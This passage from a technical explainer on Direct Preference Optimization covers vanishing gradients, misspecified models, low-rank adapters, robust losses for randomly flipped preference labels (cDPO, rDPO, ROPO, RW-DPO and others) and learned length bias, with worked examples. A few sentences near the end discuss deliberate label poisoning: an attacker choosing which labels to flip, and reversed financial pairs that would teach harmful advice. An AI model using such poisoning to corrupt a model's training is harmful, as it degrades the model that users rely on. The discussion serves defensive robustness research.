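and the pair's gradient weight has fallen to 0.12. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. The gradient fades before the model ranks the two completions correctly. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the gaps would have to be ten times as large to produce the same fading, which is possible for long completions because log-probabilities add up over every token.

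This follows from the objective that DPO was built to optimise. The optimal model's gap is the reference gap plus the difference in reward divided by $\beta$. If raters would choose the sound advice 88% of the time, the Bradley–Terry difference in reward is 2. The optimal gap in this example is then −1, because the penalty for moving away from the reference model outweighs the reward for reversing the order. A developer who wants the model to favour the sound advice needs a smaller $\beta$, a better reference model or a different loss.

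A better reference model helps only partly. Yuan and colleagues compared the total log-probabilities that three versions of Llama-3-8B gave to the chosen and rejected completions in UltraFeedback. Even the version that had already undergone preference training gave the rejected completion a higher probability in about 45% of pairs. Total log-probability falls with every added token, so in some of these pairs the chosen completion may have scored lower only because it was longer.

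Their repair, HyPO, treats the reference gap as zero whenever it is negative:

$$m_{\text{HyPO}}=\beta\big(\Delta_\theta-\max\{0,\Delta_{\text{ref}}\}\big).$$

The retirement pair now has a margin of −1 and a weight of 0.73, so training continues to raise the preferred completion's probability relative to the rejected one's. With otherwise identical settings, HyPO raised the share of test pairs that the model ranked as labelled from 55.9% to 60.4%. That share is still modest, which shows how often a model can train on preference pairs without learning to rank completions as labelled.

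Yuan and colleagues report a 41.2% average relative improvement over DPO on instruction-following benchmarks. Besides changing the reference gap, their method uses a stronger reference model and requires the chosen completion to lead by an extra amount. On the two Llama models, the full method's average win rate was 8.9 points above DPO's. Removing the stronger reference model and the extra lead lowered that win rate by 4.2 points, so the change to the reference gap accounts for a little over half the gain.

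*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) addresses the same problem by penalizing the answer that the reference model produces when it always chooses the most likely next token. The penalty applies only while the trained model assigns a higher probability to the rejected completion than to the chosen one.

Both repairs are risky when labels are wrong. If someone flips the label on the retirement question and the reference model correctly favours the sound advice, the reference gap is negative with respect to the label. DPO's gradient would fade before the model came to prefer the bad advice, but HyPO would keep training the model towards it. A negative gap doesn't show whether the label or the reference model is wrong, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify label noise.

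### When the model can't represent the right scores

DPO can fail even if training finds the exact minimum of its loss. The network can express only some of the possible ways to score completions. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO picks, from that limited set, the scores that minimise

$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,\hat p_{ij}\big),$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the true chance that raters prefer completion $i$ to $j$, $\hat p_{ij}$ is the model's estimate, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of times the dataset compares them. If the network can express the true scores, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise some comparisons must fit badly, and the counts determine which ones. Statisticians call a model that can't express the truth misspecified, and the DPO solution a projection onto what the model can express.

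Their three-answer example shows the effect of the counts. The best answer has a reward of 2, the middling one 1 and the worst 0. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the best, middling and worst answers probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1, so it can't raise the probabilities of the two better answers together. Before training, all three answers are equally likely, so the average reward is 1.

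| Comparisons in the data | Best answer | Middling answer | Worst answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10 of each pair | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 50 of middling against worst, 5 of each other pair | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.90 |

When most comparisons are between the middling and worst answers, the model can fit them only by raising $\theta$, which also makes the best answer less likely. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would not lower the average reward here, because it optimises that average directly.

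Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives each training completion an extra adjustable number, which is added to its implicit reward during training. A constraint keeps these offsets separate from anything that a small change to the network's weights could produce. In the example, the true rewards for the middling, best and worst answers split into two parts:

$$(1,2,0)=(-0.5,\,0.5,\,0)+(1.5,\,1.5,\,0).$$

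The network can learn the first part, and the offsets absorb the second. AuxDPO reaches $\theta=-0.5$ even with the lopsided data. At that value, the best answer has a probability of 0.51 and the average reward is 1.20. The guarantee holds when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the trained model close to the reference.

On real models, the evidence for AuxDPO comes mainly from benchmarks of knowledge and response ranking. After AuxDPO training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B scored 39.3% on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before training. These gains don't show that the model became safer or more honest. AuxDPO also needed nearly three times as much memory as DPO on most of the processors.

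### What follows for low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter can express fewer changes than full fine-tuning, so misspecification should in principle affect it more. Gopalan and colleagues offer some support for this. They trained two small models with rank-4 adapters in only the last block of layers, and report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO. Accuracy also tended to rise as they made more of the network trainable. Developers typically use much larger adapters that cover many layers.

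A typical adapter can probably fit every label in a set of 1,000 pairs, so it doesn't have to get one comparison wrong to fit another. The pairs the developer sampled would still affect how it handles new questions. The projection problem is more likely to appear on the training data itself when a very small adapter must fit a large and varied dataset. This is an inference from the theory, which doesn't give an adapter rank below which DPO becomes unreliable.

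We can also only infer how LoRA affects likelihood displacement. LoRA normally starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$. In the first update to a single adapted matrix, the effect of one token's hidden vector $h$ on another's, $h'$, depends on $(Ah)\cdot(Ah')$, whereas in full fine-tuning it depends on $h\cdot h'$. On average over random choices of $A$, the two products are proportional. A low rank therefore doesn't systematically reduce interference between similar completions, though it makes the interference more variable. Later updates also change $A$, so this argument is not conclusive for them.

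The adapter's rank doesn't directly affect premature satisfaction, because the gradient weight depends only on the margin. But if a small adapter or a low learning rate keeps the model close to the reference model, more pairs may still be in the reference model's order when training stops.

Developers can't detect any of this from a rising margin. They can record the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected completions separately, and count how often the trained model gives the chosen completion the higher log-probability, without subtracting the reference model's values. They also have to generate new answers and read them to find out whether the displaced probability has gone to harmless paraphrases or harmful answers.

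## Random label errors and the losses that correct for them

Those failures can occur even when every label is correct. Preference datasets usually contain some wrong labels too, and random errors, such as misclicks, are the easiest to correct for. They don't depend on what the two completions contain, so correct labels outnumber them on every kind of question. A developer who knows roughly how common these errors are can adjust the loss to compensate.

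### How flips shrink a preference

In the random-flip model, chance swaps each label with the same probability $\varepsilon$, which is below one half. Suppose raters prefer the first of two completions with probability $p$. The dataset then records that preference with probability

$$q=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)=\tfrac12+(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

Random label flips pull every preference toward 50%. If the true preference for a response is 0.90 and 20% of labels are flipped, the response is preferred in $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$ of the labels. Liang and colleagues prove that the ideal DPO solution reproduces this 0.74. It fits a margin of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the proportion of labels that prefer the response, so the flips reduce the margin from 2.20 to 1.05 but leave it positive.

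| True preference | True margin | Recorded preference with 20% flips | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.79 | 1.35 |

Random flips shrink the fitted margin most for strong preferences. If 20% of labels are flipped, even a unanimous preference appears in only 80% of the labels, so no fitted margin can exceed $\log 4$, about 1.39.

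This shrinkage can change which answer the model gives when the reference model makes the wrong one more probable. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model makes the bad retirement advice about 4.5 times as probable as the sound advice, a log-probability gap of −1.5. Clean labels would raise the gap by 2.20, to 0.70, making the sound advice more probable. With 20% flips the gap rises by only 1.05, to −0.45, so the bad advice remains more probable. Lowering $\beta$ would restore the full rise, but it would also let individual wrong labels move the model further.

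### Experiments with added flips

Researchers usually test for damage from label errors by flipping a known share of the labels in an existing dataset. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with rank-16 LoRA adapters on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. A reward model compared each trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% means the reward model rates the two models as equally good. The figures below are averages over three runs.

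| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | same as DPO | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | same as DPO | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The methods in the last four rows are attempts to make DPO more robust, and RW-DPO is the paper's own. cDPO and rDPO received the true flip rate, which a developer wouldn't normally know. DPO's win rate fell steadily as flips increased, but PLC-DPO's and RW-DPO's did not. The small rise for RW-DPO at 30% is within the variation between runs.

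Training length mattered as much as the flipped labels. DPO trained on clean labels for one pass through the data won only 37.8% of comparisons against the clean model trained for two passes. DPO trained for two passes with 20% of the labels flipped won 41.7% against the same model.

In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how flipped safety labels affect DPO (the first version of their method was called wDPO). They trained Pythia-2.8B on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, with the safer completion as the chosen one, and used judge models to count unsafe answers to test prompts. One judge rated 73% of the starting model's answers unsafe. DPO reduced this to 57% with the published labels, but only to 69% when 30% of them were flipped, so the flips removed about three quarters of the benefit. A second judge rated far fewer answers unsafe (27% for the starting model, 19% with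 the published labels and 25% with the flipped ones), but the proportional loss was similar.

The first judge rated 13% of CompassDPO's answers unsafe with no added flips and 22% with 30% flips. These rates were 44 and 47 points lower than DPO's, respectively. Most of the improvement over DPO therefore can't come from undoing the added flips.

Even a very high flip rate does little damage on an easy task. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier to label the pairs and kept only pairs whose scores clearly differed. With 40% of the labels flipped, continuations from the model trained with DPO scored 0.88 on average, against 0.99 with clean labels. Their corrected loss, rDPO, restored the score to 0.99.

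### Why reported damage varies so much

Liang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a 10% increase in the noise rate can reduce DPO's win rate by 30%. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, flipping 10% of the labels lowered DPO's result by about four points. Part of the difference comes from what researchers measure. Random flips shrink margins but preserve their signs, so a test that measures only whether the model orders two completions correctly may show little damage. The quality of generated answers depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point, and it can get worse as soon as margins shrink.

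Errors already present in the dataset also matter. If a share $a$ of the labels is already randomly wrong and a researcher flips a further share $b$, the total flip rate satisfies

$$1-2\varepsilon=(1-2a)(1-2b).$$

Randomly flipping 20% of the labels in a dataset where 15% are already wrong at random leaves 29% wrong. The "no flips" condition still contains the original errors, so comparing the two conditions understates the damage from all the errors together. UltraFeedback contains mistakes by its judge model, whereas the same classifier labelled the film reviews and scored the results.

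Longer training can help or hurt when some labels are wrong. A model that has barely changed from its starting point still needs more training, as in Luo and colleagues' second pass, but a model with enough capacity that trains for much longer can start memorising individual flipped labels. Results from one training length therefore don't transfer easily to another.

### When a model can tolerate flips

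Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse how randomly flipped labels affect a model's ability to rank the two responses in a new pair. At the start of training, correct and flipped labels produce gradients of equal size in opposite directions. If a fraction $\varepsilon < 1/2$ of the labels is flipped, the average gradient therefore keeps its direction but shrinks to $1-2\varepsilon$ of its original size.

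Randomness in which labels are flipped also adds an error to the average, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ as the number of pairs $N$ grows. To keep this error equally small relative to the push, $N$ must grow in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. Compared with having no flips, this requires about 1.6 times as many pairs at 10% flips, 2.8 times at 20%, and 25 times at 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues derive the same factor for rDPO in a log-linear model.

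Im and Li's theorem adds the shape of the data. They represent prompts as points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, in two clusters with opposite preferred answers. The number $\gamma$ measures how concentrated each cluster is. If the clusters are far enough apart and training is short, then with high probability the share of new pairs that the model orders wrongly is at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)\quad\text{whenever}\quad \varepsilon\le\frac12-\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

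where $c$ is a constant. The bound on errors doesn't contain the flip rate. With tight clusters and plenty of pairs, accuracy can stay almost perfect until the flip rate gets close to 50%, where the labels carry no information. With looser clusters or fewer pairs, accuracy starts falling much earlier.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with statements that express or reject a particular trait, at flip rates from 0 to 50%. For "willingness to make acausal trades", the average embeddings of the two kinds of statement were 18.3 units apart, and accuracy held up well as flips increased. For "desire to remove safety precautions", they were only 5.1 units apart, and accuracy declined sooner. Results also varied by model. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B was best at both separating the statements and tolerating flips, and a smaller Llama model was worst at both.

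Im and Li suggest measuring this separation before training to decide whether a dataset needs a noise-robust loss. The theory covers one-token answers and the early part of training, so it can't predict when a model will begin to memorise wrong labels. It also counts any positive margin as a correct ordering.

### Putting the flip rate into the loss

The most direct correction is to include the flips in the probability of each label. Write $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ for the ordinary DPO loss at margin $m$. A loss that accounts for a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ is

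$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flip}}=-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

With unlimited labels and the right $\varepsilon$, minimising this loss recovers the true margin. For the 0.90 preference, the loss is lowest when the expression in brackets equals 0.74, which happens when $\sigma(m)=0.90$. Luo and colleagues trace this approach to 1988 work by the statistician J. B. Copas. In their simulations with random flips, the average relative error in the estimated preference coefficients was 0.39 with this loss and 0.63 with DPO.

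Conservative DPO, or cDPO, instead uses label smoothing. It treats every label as partly right and partly wrong:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m).$$

cDPO's gradient weight is $\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon$, which reaches zero when $\sigma(m)=1-\varepsilon$. At a flip rate of 20%, training stops increasing a pair's margin at 1.39 and lowers it if it goes higher. This reduces the benefit of memorising wrong labels, but it doesn't undo the shrinkage. The flipped labels have already reduced the 0.90 preference to 0.74, and smoothing reduces it again, to $0.8\times0.74+0.2\times0.26=0.644$. The fitted margin falls from 1.05 to 0.59. That may help explain why cDPO did worse than ordinary DPO in Luo and colleagues' tests, even though it was given the correct flip rate.

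*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) identified a related weakness in cDPO. It replaced yes-or-no labels with soft labels from a language model, which give a probability $\hat p$ that the first completion is better, such as 70%. With these labels, cDPO puts weight $\hat p$ on the observed order and $1-\hat p$ on the reverse, so a pair at 50% pushes the margin back to zero. cDPO performed poorly when most of the soft labels were only moderately confident. The paper's alternative, GDPO, multiplies the margin inside the loss by $2\hat p-1$, so a 50% pair has no effect and a 95% pair counts almost as much as in DPO.

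In one toy problem from the paper, with 100 possible actions, the training examples came from two clusters of actions, one with low rewards. cDPO reproduced the preference probabilities accurately, but its most likely action had a low reward. DPO and GDPO gave more probability to high-reward actions. This illustrates that a method can fit the labels accurately and still favour a bad answer, though the problem is much simpler than language generation.

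### A loss that is right on average

Chowdhury and colleagues' rDPO subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Its average over random flips equals the DPO loss on the clean label. To see why, let $m$ be the margin under the clean label. The dataset shows that label with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Otherwise it shows the reversed label, which changes $m$ to $-m$. The average is

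$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(m)-\varepsilon\ell(-m)\big]+\varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-m)-\varepsilon\ell(m)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The two $\ell(-m)$ terms cancel, which leaves $\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(m)$. The numerator is $1-2\varepsilon$, so the result is $\ell(m)$.

rDPO's correction works only on average. At a margin of 3 and a flip rate of 20%, the clean DPO loss is 0.05, while the rDPO loss is −0.95 if the label is correct and 4.05 if it is flipped. With few similar pairs, their average loss can be far from its expected value.

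rDPO also increases the gradient weight of every pair by the same amount, to $\sigma(-m)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$. Flipped pairs therefore push the model harder in the wrong direction, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge, but the larger number of correct pairs also pushes harder in the right one. The table compares the weights for an assumed flip rate of 20%. A negative weight pushes the model away from the labelled order.

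| Loss | Margin −3 | Margin 0 | Margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Flip-aware likelihood | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| cDPO | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| rDPO | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 |

The flip-aware likelihood gives almost no weight to a pair when the model strongly favours the response labelled as worse. This limits the harm from flipped labels, but correctly labelled pairs that the model gets badly wrong receive the same small weight.

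rDPO's weight never falls to zero, however well the model fits a pair. As the margin grows, the loss for that pair falls without limit. A model that can fit every label separately, flipped ones included, can therefore keep lowering its total loss by memorising all of them. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their theory by bounding the model's parameters. In practice, a developer has to limit training in some other way, for example by stopping early.

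Guessing too high a flip rate can be just as damaging. If the dataset records a preference with probability $q$ and the developer assumes a flip rate of $\hat\varepsilon$, the ideal rDPO solution estimates the true preference as

$$\frac{q-\hat\varepsilon}{1-2\hat\varepsilon}.$$

For $q=0.74$ and a true error rate of 20%, assuming the correct rate gives an estimate of 0.90. Assuming 10% gives 0.80, which only partially corrects for the errors. Assuming 26% gives 1, and the margin grows without limit. The published estimates of 20–40% noise largely count disagreement as error, so using one as $\hat\varepsilon$ could easily overcorrect.

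Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning the flip rate by cross-validation. But if the validation labels contain the same flips and the developer scores them with the ordinary DPO loss, the uncorrected model, which reproduces 0.74, scores best. Luo and colleagues tuned every method in their simulations on clean validation labels. Even so, when the training labels had no flips, rDPO's relative error was 0.45, compared with 0.16 for DPO, because rDPO's settings always assumed some flips.

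### Whether the corrections work by correcting flips

cDPO did worse than DPO, and rDPO did better, at every flip rate in Luo and colleagues' experiment. The same order appears in results without added flips. In the CompassDPO tests on Llama-3-8B, one judge counted 38% unsafe answers with cDPO, 27% with DPO and 7% with rDPO. Two of the other three models showed the same order. Chowdhury and colleagues found it on HH-RLHF too, where cDPO, DPO and rDPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate by 39%, 46% and 51%.

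The losses' gradient weights follow the same order. rDPO may do better partly because it corrects real errors in these datasets, and partly because it keeps updating the model on pairs that DPO has almost finished learning, which would help any undertrained model. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing rDPO with DPO trained at a higher learning rate or for more passes through the data.

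### Reweighting and reversing individual pairs

Using a single flip rate means treating every label as equally likely to be wrong. Other methods use the model's margins to guess which labels are wrong. Liang and colleagues' ROPO alternates between training the model and discarding the pairs with the highest loss. Formally, each pair has a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to the number of pairs the developer wants to keep. The best solution gives weight 1 to the pairs with the lowest loss and 0 to the rest.

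The DPO loss is poor at separating flipped pairs from correct ones. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, raters prefer the better answer only 60% of the time and the flip rate is 30%. For that case, their result guarantees a higher loss for a flipped pair than for a correct one only if the model's preference probabilities are within four percentage points of their ideal values, and few models are that close halfway through training.

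ROPO therefore also changes the gradient weight to

$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(1+\alpha\,\sigma(m)\big).$$

With $\alpha=10$, ROPO's weight peaks near a margin of −0.2 and falls to 0.33 for a pair whose label strongly conflicts with the model's ranking, where DPO's weight would approach 1. ROPO also generates new answers to recover information lost with the discarded prompts. In tests with Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, Liang and colleagues report that ROPO's win rate fell by at most 4% when 40% of the labels were artificially flipped.

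CompassDPO keeps pairs that may be mislabelled but limits their influence. After the first 30% of training, it mixes in the loss for the reversed label on the few pairs in each batch whose labels conflict most with the model's ranking. It then partly reduces losses above the batch's 70th percentile. In an ablation on Pythia-2.8B, limiting high losses helped more than mixing in reversed labels. Some high-loss pairs are probably labelled correctly but difficult, so Liu and colleagues reduce their influence instead of discarding them.

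*RE-PO* estimates the probability that each pair's label is correct and uses that probability to reweight the pair. It reports win-rate gains of up to 7.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following.

RW-DPO gives each pair a reliability weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and models the chance of the observed label as

$$w_i\,\sigma(m_i)+(1-w_i)\,\sigma(-m_i).$$

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 removes the pair's influence, and 0 reverses the label. Without a penalty, this formula would reverse every label that the model contradicts, even slightly, so Luo and colleagues add a penalty for lowering a weight below 1. A pair then keeps its full weight unless the model contradicts its label by more than a chosen cutoff. The penalty stops growing once a weight gets very low, so strong enough evidence can reverse a label completely.

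In simulations that flipped only labels with a true margin of at least 3.5, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and just 0.8% of the correct labels. It did much worse with language models, flagging only 30–31% of the flips and 11–13% of the correct labels, and at most half of its flags were right. The language-model settings also kept every weight from falling below about 0.54, so the method could not fully reverse a label and mostly ignored the ones it flagged.

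PLC-DPO mixes every pair's loss with the reversed loss, using a fixed formula based on the margin. When 20% of the labels were flipped, 20% of its total correction fell on flipped pairs, the share expected by chance. Yet its average win rate was 54.0%, almost the same as RW-DPO's 54.1%. Finding the flipped labels was apparently not necessary for a high win rate in this test, which complicates the usual explanation for these methods' success.

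Both methods also beat DPO when no flips were added, by a wide margin after one pass through the data, when RW-DPO had a win rate of 48.8% and DPO 37.8%. Errors already in UltraFeedback could explain some of the gap, but the methods may also move the model faster towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Both methods slightly reduced the model's accuracy at ordering clean pairs, which is hard to explain if their main effect was to correct for wrong labels.

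### What one label can reveal

Better algorithms can't fully solve the detection problem, because honest raters sometimes disagree with the majority. Suppose a developer somehow knows that a pair's true margin is $d$ and wants to decide from its one label whether chance flipped it. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, the best rule is to assume a flip whenever the label contradicts the margin. Luo and colleagues prove that this rule is wrong with probability

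$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry probability that an honest rater picks the less popular completion, which is 27% at a margin of 1.

Real flip rates should be well below 50%, which makes an individual flip harder to identify. At a flip rate of 10% and a true margin of 1, a label that contradicts the margin has only a 23% chance of being a flip, and more often reflects an honest rater's minority view. Flagging such labels would catch more honest labels than flips unless the margin exceeds $\log 9$, about 2.2. Below that, flagging nothing minimizes mistakes but misses every flip.

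Finding every flip in a large dataset requires far larger margins. Luo and colleagues show that margins somewhat above $\log n$ are enough for $n$ pairs, and that finding every flip becomes impossible as $n$ grows if a fixed share of the margins stays bounded. For their 19,852 pairs, $\log n$ is about 9.9. At that margin, only about one honest rater in 20,000 would choose the less popular completion, which is far more agreement than raters show on ordinary preference data.

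These limits assume that the developer knows the true margins. In practice, the developer estimates the margins with a model trained on the same labels, and that model may have learned the errors it is supposed to find.

### Errors that the labels share

If someone reverses every label in a dataset and replaces every RW-DPO weight $w_i$ with $1-w_i$, the model's probability for each reported label stays the same. We therefore can't tell from the data alone whether the labels are mostly right or mostly wrong. Only the penalty distinguishes the two cases, and it favours the labels as reported. On Puri and Prakash's reversed financial pairs, RW-DPO would treat the harmful answers as correct. If a few pairs had not been reversed, it would treat those as the errors.

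The starting model's knowledge doesn't automatically prevent this, because RW-DPO relies on margins, which start at zero even if that model strongly favours sound advice. The first updates then move the margins in the direction most labels support.

Yang and colleagues show that, in log-linear models, some label flips shift the gradient much more than others. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can therefore do more harm than random errors in the same number of labels.

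Accidental errors can also mislead these methods when they follow a pattern, even if most labels are correct. Suppose raters always pick the more cautious-sounding of two pieces of financial advice, and that answer is usually also the sounder one. Few labels are then wrong, but a preference for caution explains all of them. If DPO learns that preference, the wrong labels match the model's preferences and keep their full weight. Luo and colleagues give a geometric version of this case, in which RW-DPO starts from the misled DPO solution and stays near it.

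Their simulations show that the corrections may help little. In one set, the features had a skewed distribution, and labels were more likely to be flipped when an irrelevant feature had a high value. With 10% of labels flipped, DPO's estimate of what raters wanted was 16 degrees from the true direction and RW-DPO's was 14 degrees, compared with 9 degrees for a model trained on the correct labels. With 40% flipped, DPO and RW-DPO were both more than 58 degrees off.

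## Labels that reward length, flattery and other unintended features

Random flips only weaken a preference that raters already have, but labels that consistently follow length or flattery add one the developer never intended.

### How the loss learns a preference for length

Suppose a log-linear model describes each completion by two features, its quality and its length in hundreds of words. If $\Delta q$ and $\Delta\ell$ are the differences between the chosen and the rejected completion, the margin is

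$$m=a\,\Delta q+b\,\Delta\ell,$$

and training sets $a$ and $b$. The developer would like $b$ to be zero.

Now suppose that when two answers are equally good but one is 100 words longer, raters pick the longer one 60% of the time. Quality can't explain those choices, because $\Delta q$ is zero, so $b$ has to. The DPO loss on these pairs is lowest when $\sigma(b)=0.6$, which gives $b=\log 1.5$, about 0.41. An estimate from $n$ such pairs has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{0.24\,n}$, so more labels narrow the range around 0.41:

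| Equally good pairs | Typical 95% range for $b$ |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 to 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 to 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 to 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 0.39 to 0.42 |

With 100 pairs, the length preference is barely distinguishable from chance. Collecting 100,000 makes the estimate very precise but brings it no closer to zero. A quality gap that raters recognise 75% of the time corresponds to a score difference of $\log 3$, about 1.1, which about 270 extra words would offset in this model.

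DPO can turn a mild tendency among raters into a strong one in the model. The optimal model multiplies each completion's reference probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward implied by the labels. Suppose that, between two equally good answers, 100 extra words multiply the odds of raters preferring the longer one by 1.5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal model multiplies the longer answer's relative probability by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the factor is only 2.25. Training usually stops well short of this optimum, but a low $\beta$ still makes a small bias more dangerous.

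The model can pick up a length preference even when raters don't care about length. If the better answer in every pair is also 100 words longer, the labels can't separate $a$ from $b$, and gradient descent from zero raises both. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) may show this in practice. It reports a correlation of 0.53 between length and score for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, although the training data had no explicit preference for length. The paper's own correction lowered the correlation only to 0.47, the best result among the methods it compared. Some correlation is legitimate if the longer answers were better.

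### How much longer DPO makes answers

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on two sets of human comparisons. On average, the chosen completions were 5% longer than the rejected ones in HH-RLHF and 8% longer in a set of Reddit summaries. After DPO, Pythia-2.8B wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of $\beta$ produced longer answers, as the calculation above predicts.

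Longer answers also make DPO look better than it is, because judge models tend to favour them. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared Tülu 2 models before and after DPO. On the usual version of AlpacaEval, DPO raised their win rates by 4.7 to 8.3 points. The gains were 3.2 to 7.0 points when the test matched the lengths of the competing answers, so most of the improvement wasn't due to length.

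The problem can grow in iterated DPO, where the current model writes new pairs of answers, a reward model labels them, and the next round trains on those labels. If both models lean toward longer answers, each round adds to the bias. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tracked this effect in a Mistral-7B model through four rounds after an initial DPO run on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs.

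| Training | Average answer, in characters |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 901 |
| Initial DPO | 1,409 |
| Iterated DPO | 1,709 |
| Iterated DPO with a length penalty on the reward | 1,689 |
| Iterated DPO with Park and colleagues' correction | 1,613 |
| Iterated training on the model's own implicit rewards | 2,412 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 1,187 |

### Correcting for length

Park and colleagues' correction charges the model for each token. They subtract $\alpha|y|$ from the reward in the original objective, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a completion, and repeat the DPO derivation. The quantity inside the loss becomes

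$$m+\alpha\big(|y_c|-|y_r|\big).$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.01, a pair whose chosen completion is 100 tokens longer starts with a margin of 1 instead of 0, and its gradient weight falls from 0.50 to 0.27. If the chosen completion is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. In the two-feature example, the right $\alpha$ would equal $b$, because the added term would then account for the raters' length preference and leave the model's log-probabilities to account for quality.

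This worked well in a single round of training. Models trained with the length term and a low $\beta$ gave answers of the same average length as ordinary DPO models trained at a $\beta$ of 0.5, and their win rates were close to 20% higher on HH-RLHF and 15% higher on the summaries. At the same $\beta$, adding the term shortened answers without significantly changing the win rate, which is encouraging because the judge, GPT-4, tends to favour longer answers.

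It removed much less in the iterated experiment, about 100 of the 1,709 characters. Kim and colleagues instead tried to preserve the mix of reasons behind the original labels. GPT-4o guessed why raters had preferred each chosen answer, for example because it was concise or vivid. A classifier then assigned such reasons to new prompts in the original proportions, and the model received them as instructions when writing its answers. This kept answers short without targeting length. It also raised the agreement between the model's implicit rewards and human honesty labels from 63% to 81%, while agreement fell for both other iterated methods. This test measures how the model ranks answers, so it doesn't show that the model wrote more honest ones.

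Other corrections change the data. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method that adds explicit length instructions to the prompts, so that the model learns to treat length as something a user can request. Developers can also add pairs of equally good answers with different lengths and label them as ties. On a tie, the loss is lowest when $b$ is zero. If the example dataset had as many ties as biased pairs, with the same length difference, $b$ would fall from 0.41 to 0.20. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Moya and colleagues that proposes training on ties to reduce unintended correlations. Someone still has to judge that two answers are equally good without being swayed by their length.

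*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) uses length-balanced sampling, which in its simplest form means discarding pairs until the longer answer wins half the time. This is the right correction if raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. But if longer answers win 60% of comparisons because they are better, discarding pairs this way cuts their odds of winning by a third. A longer answer would then win only 40% of the time against an equally good shorter one, so the developer would have introduced a bias against length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found signs of overcorrection in state-of-the-art reward models, some of which penalised verbose answers, while an older DeBERTa model rewarded them.

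### When one correction causes another bias

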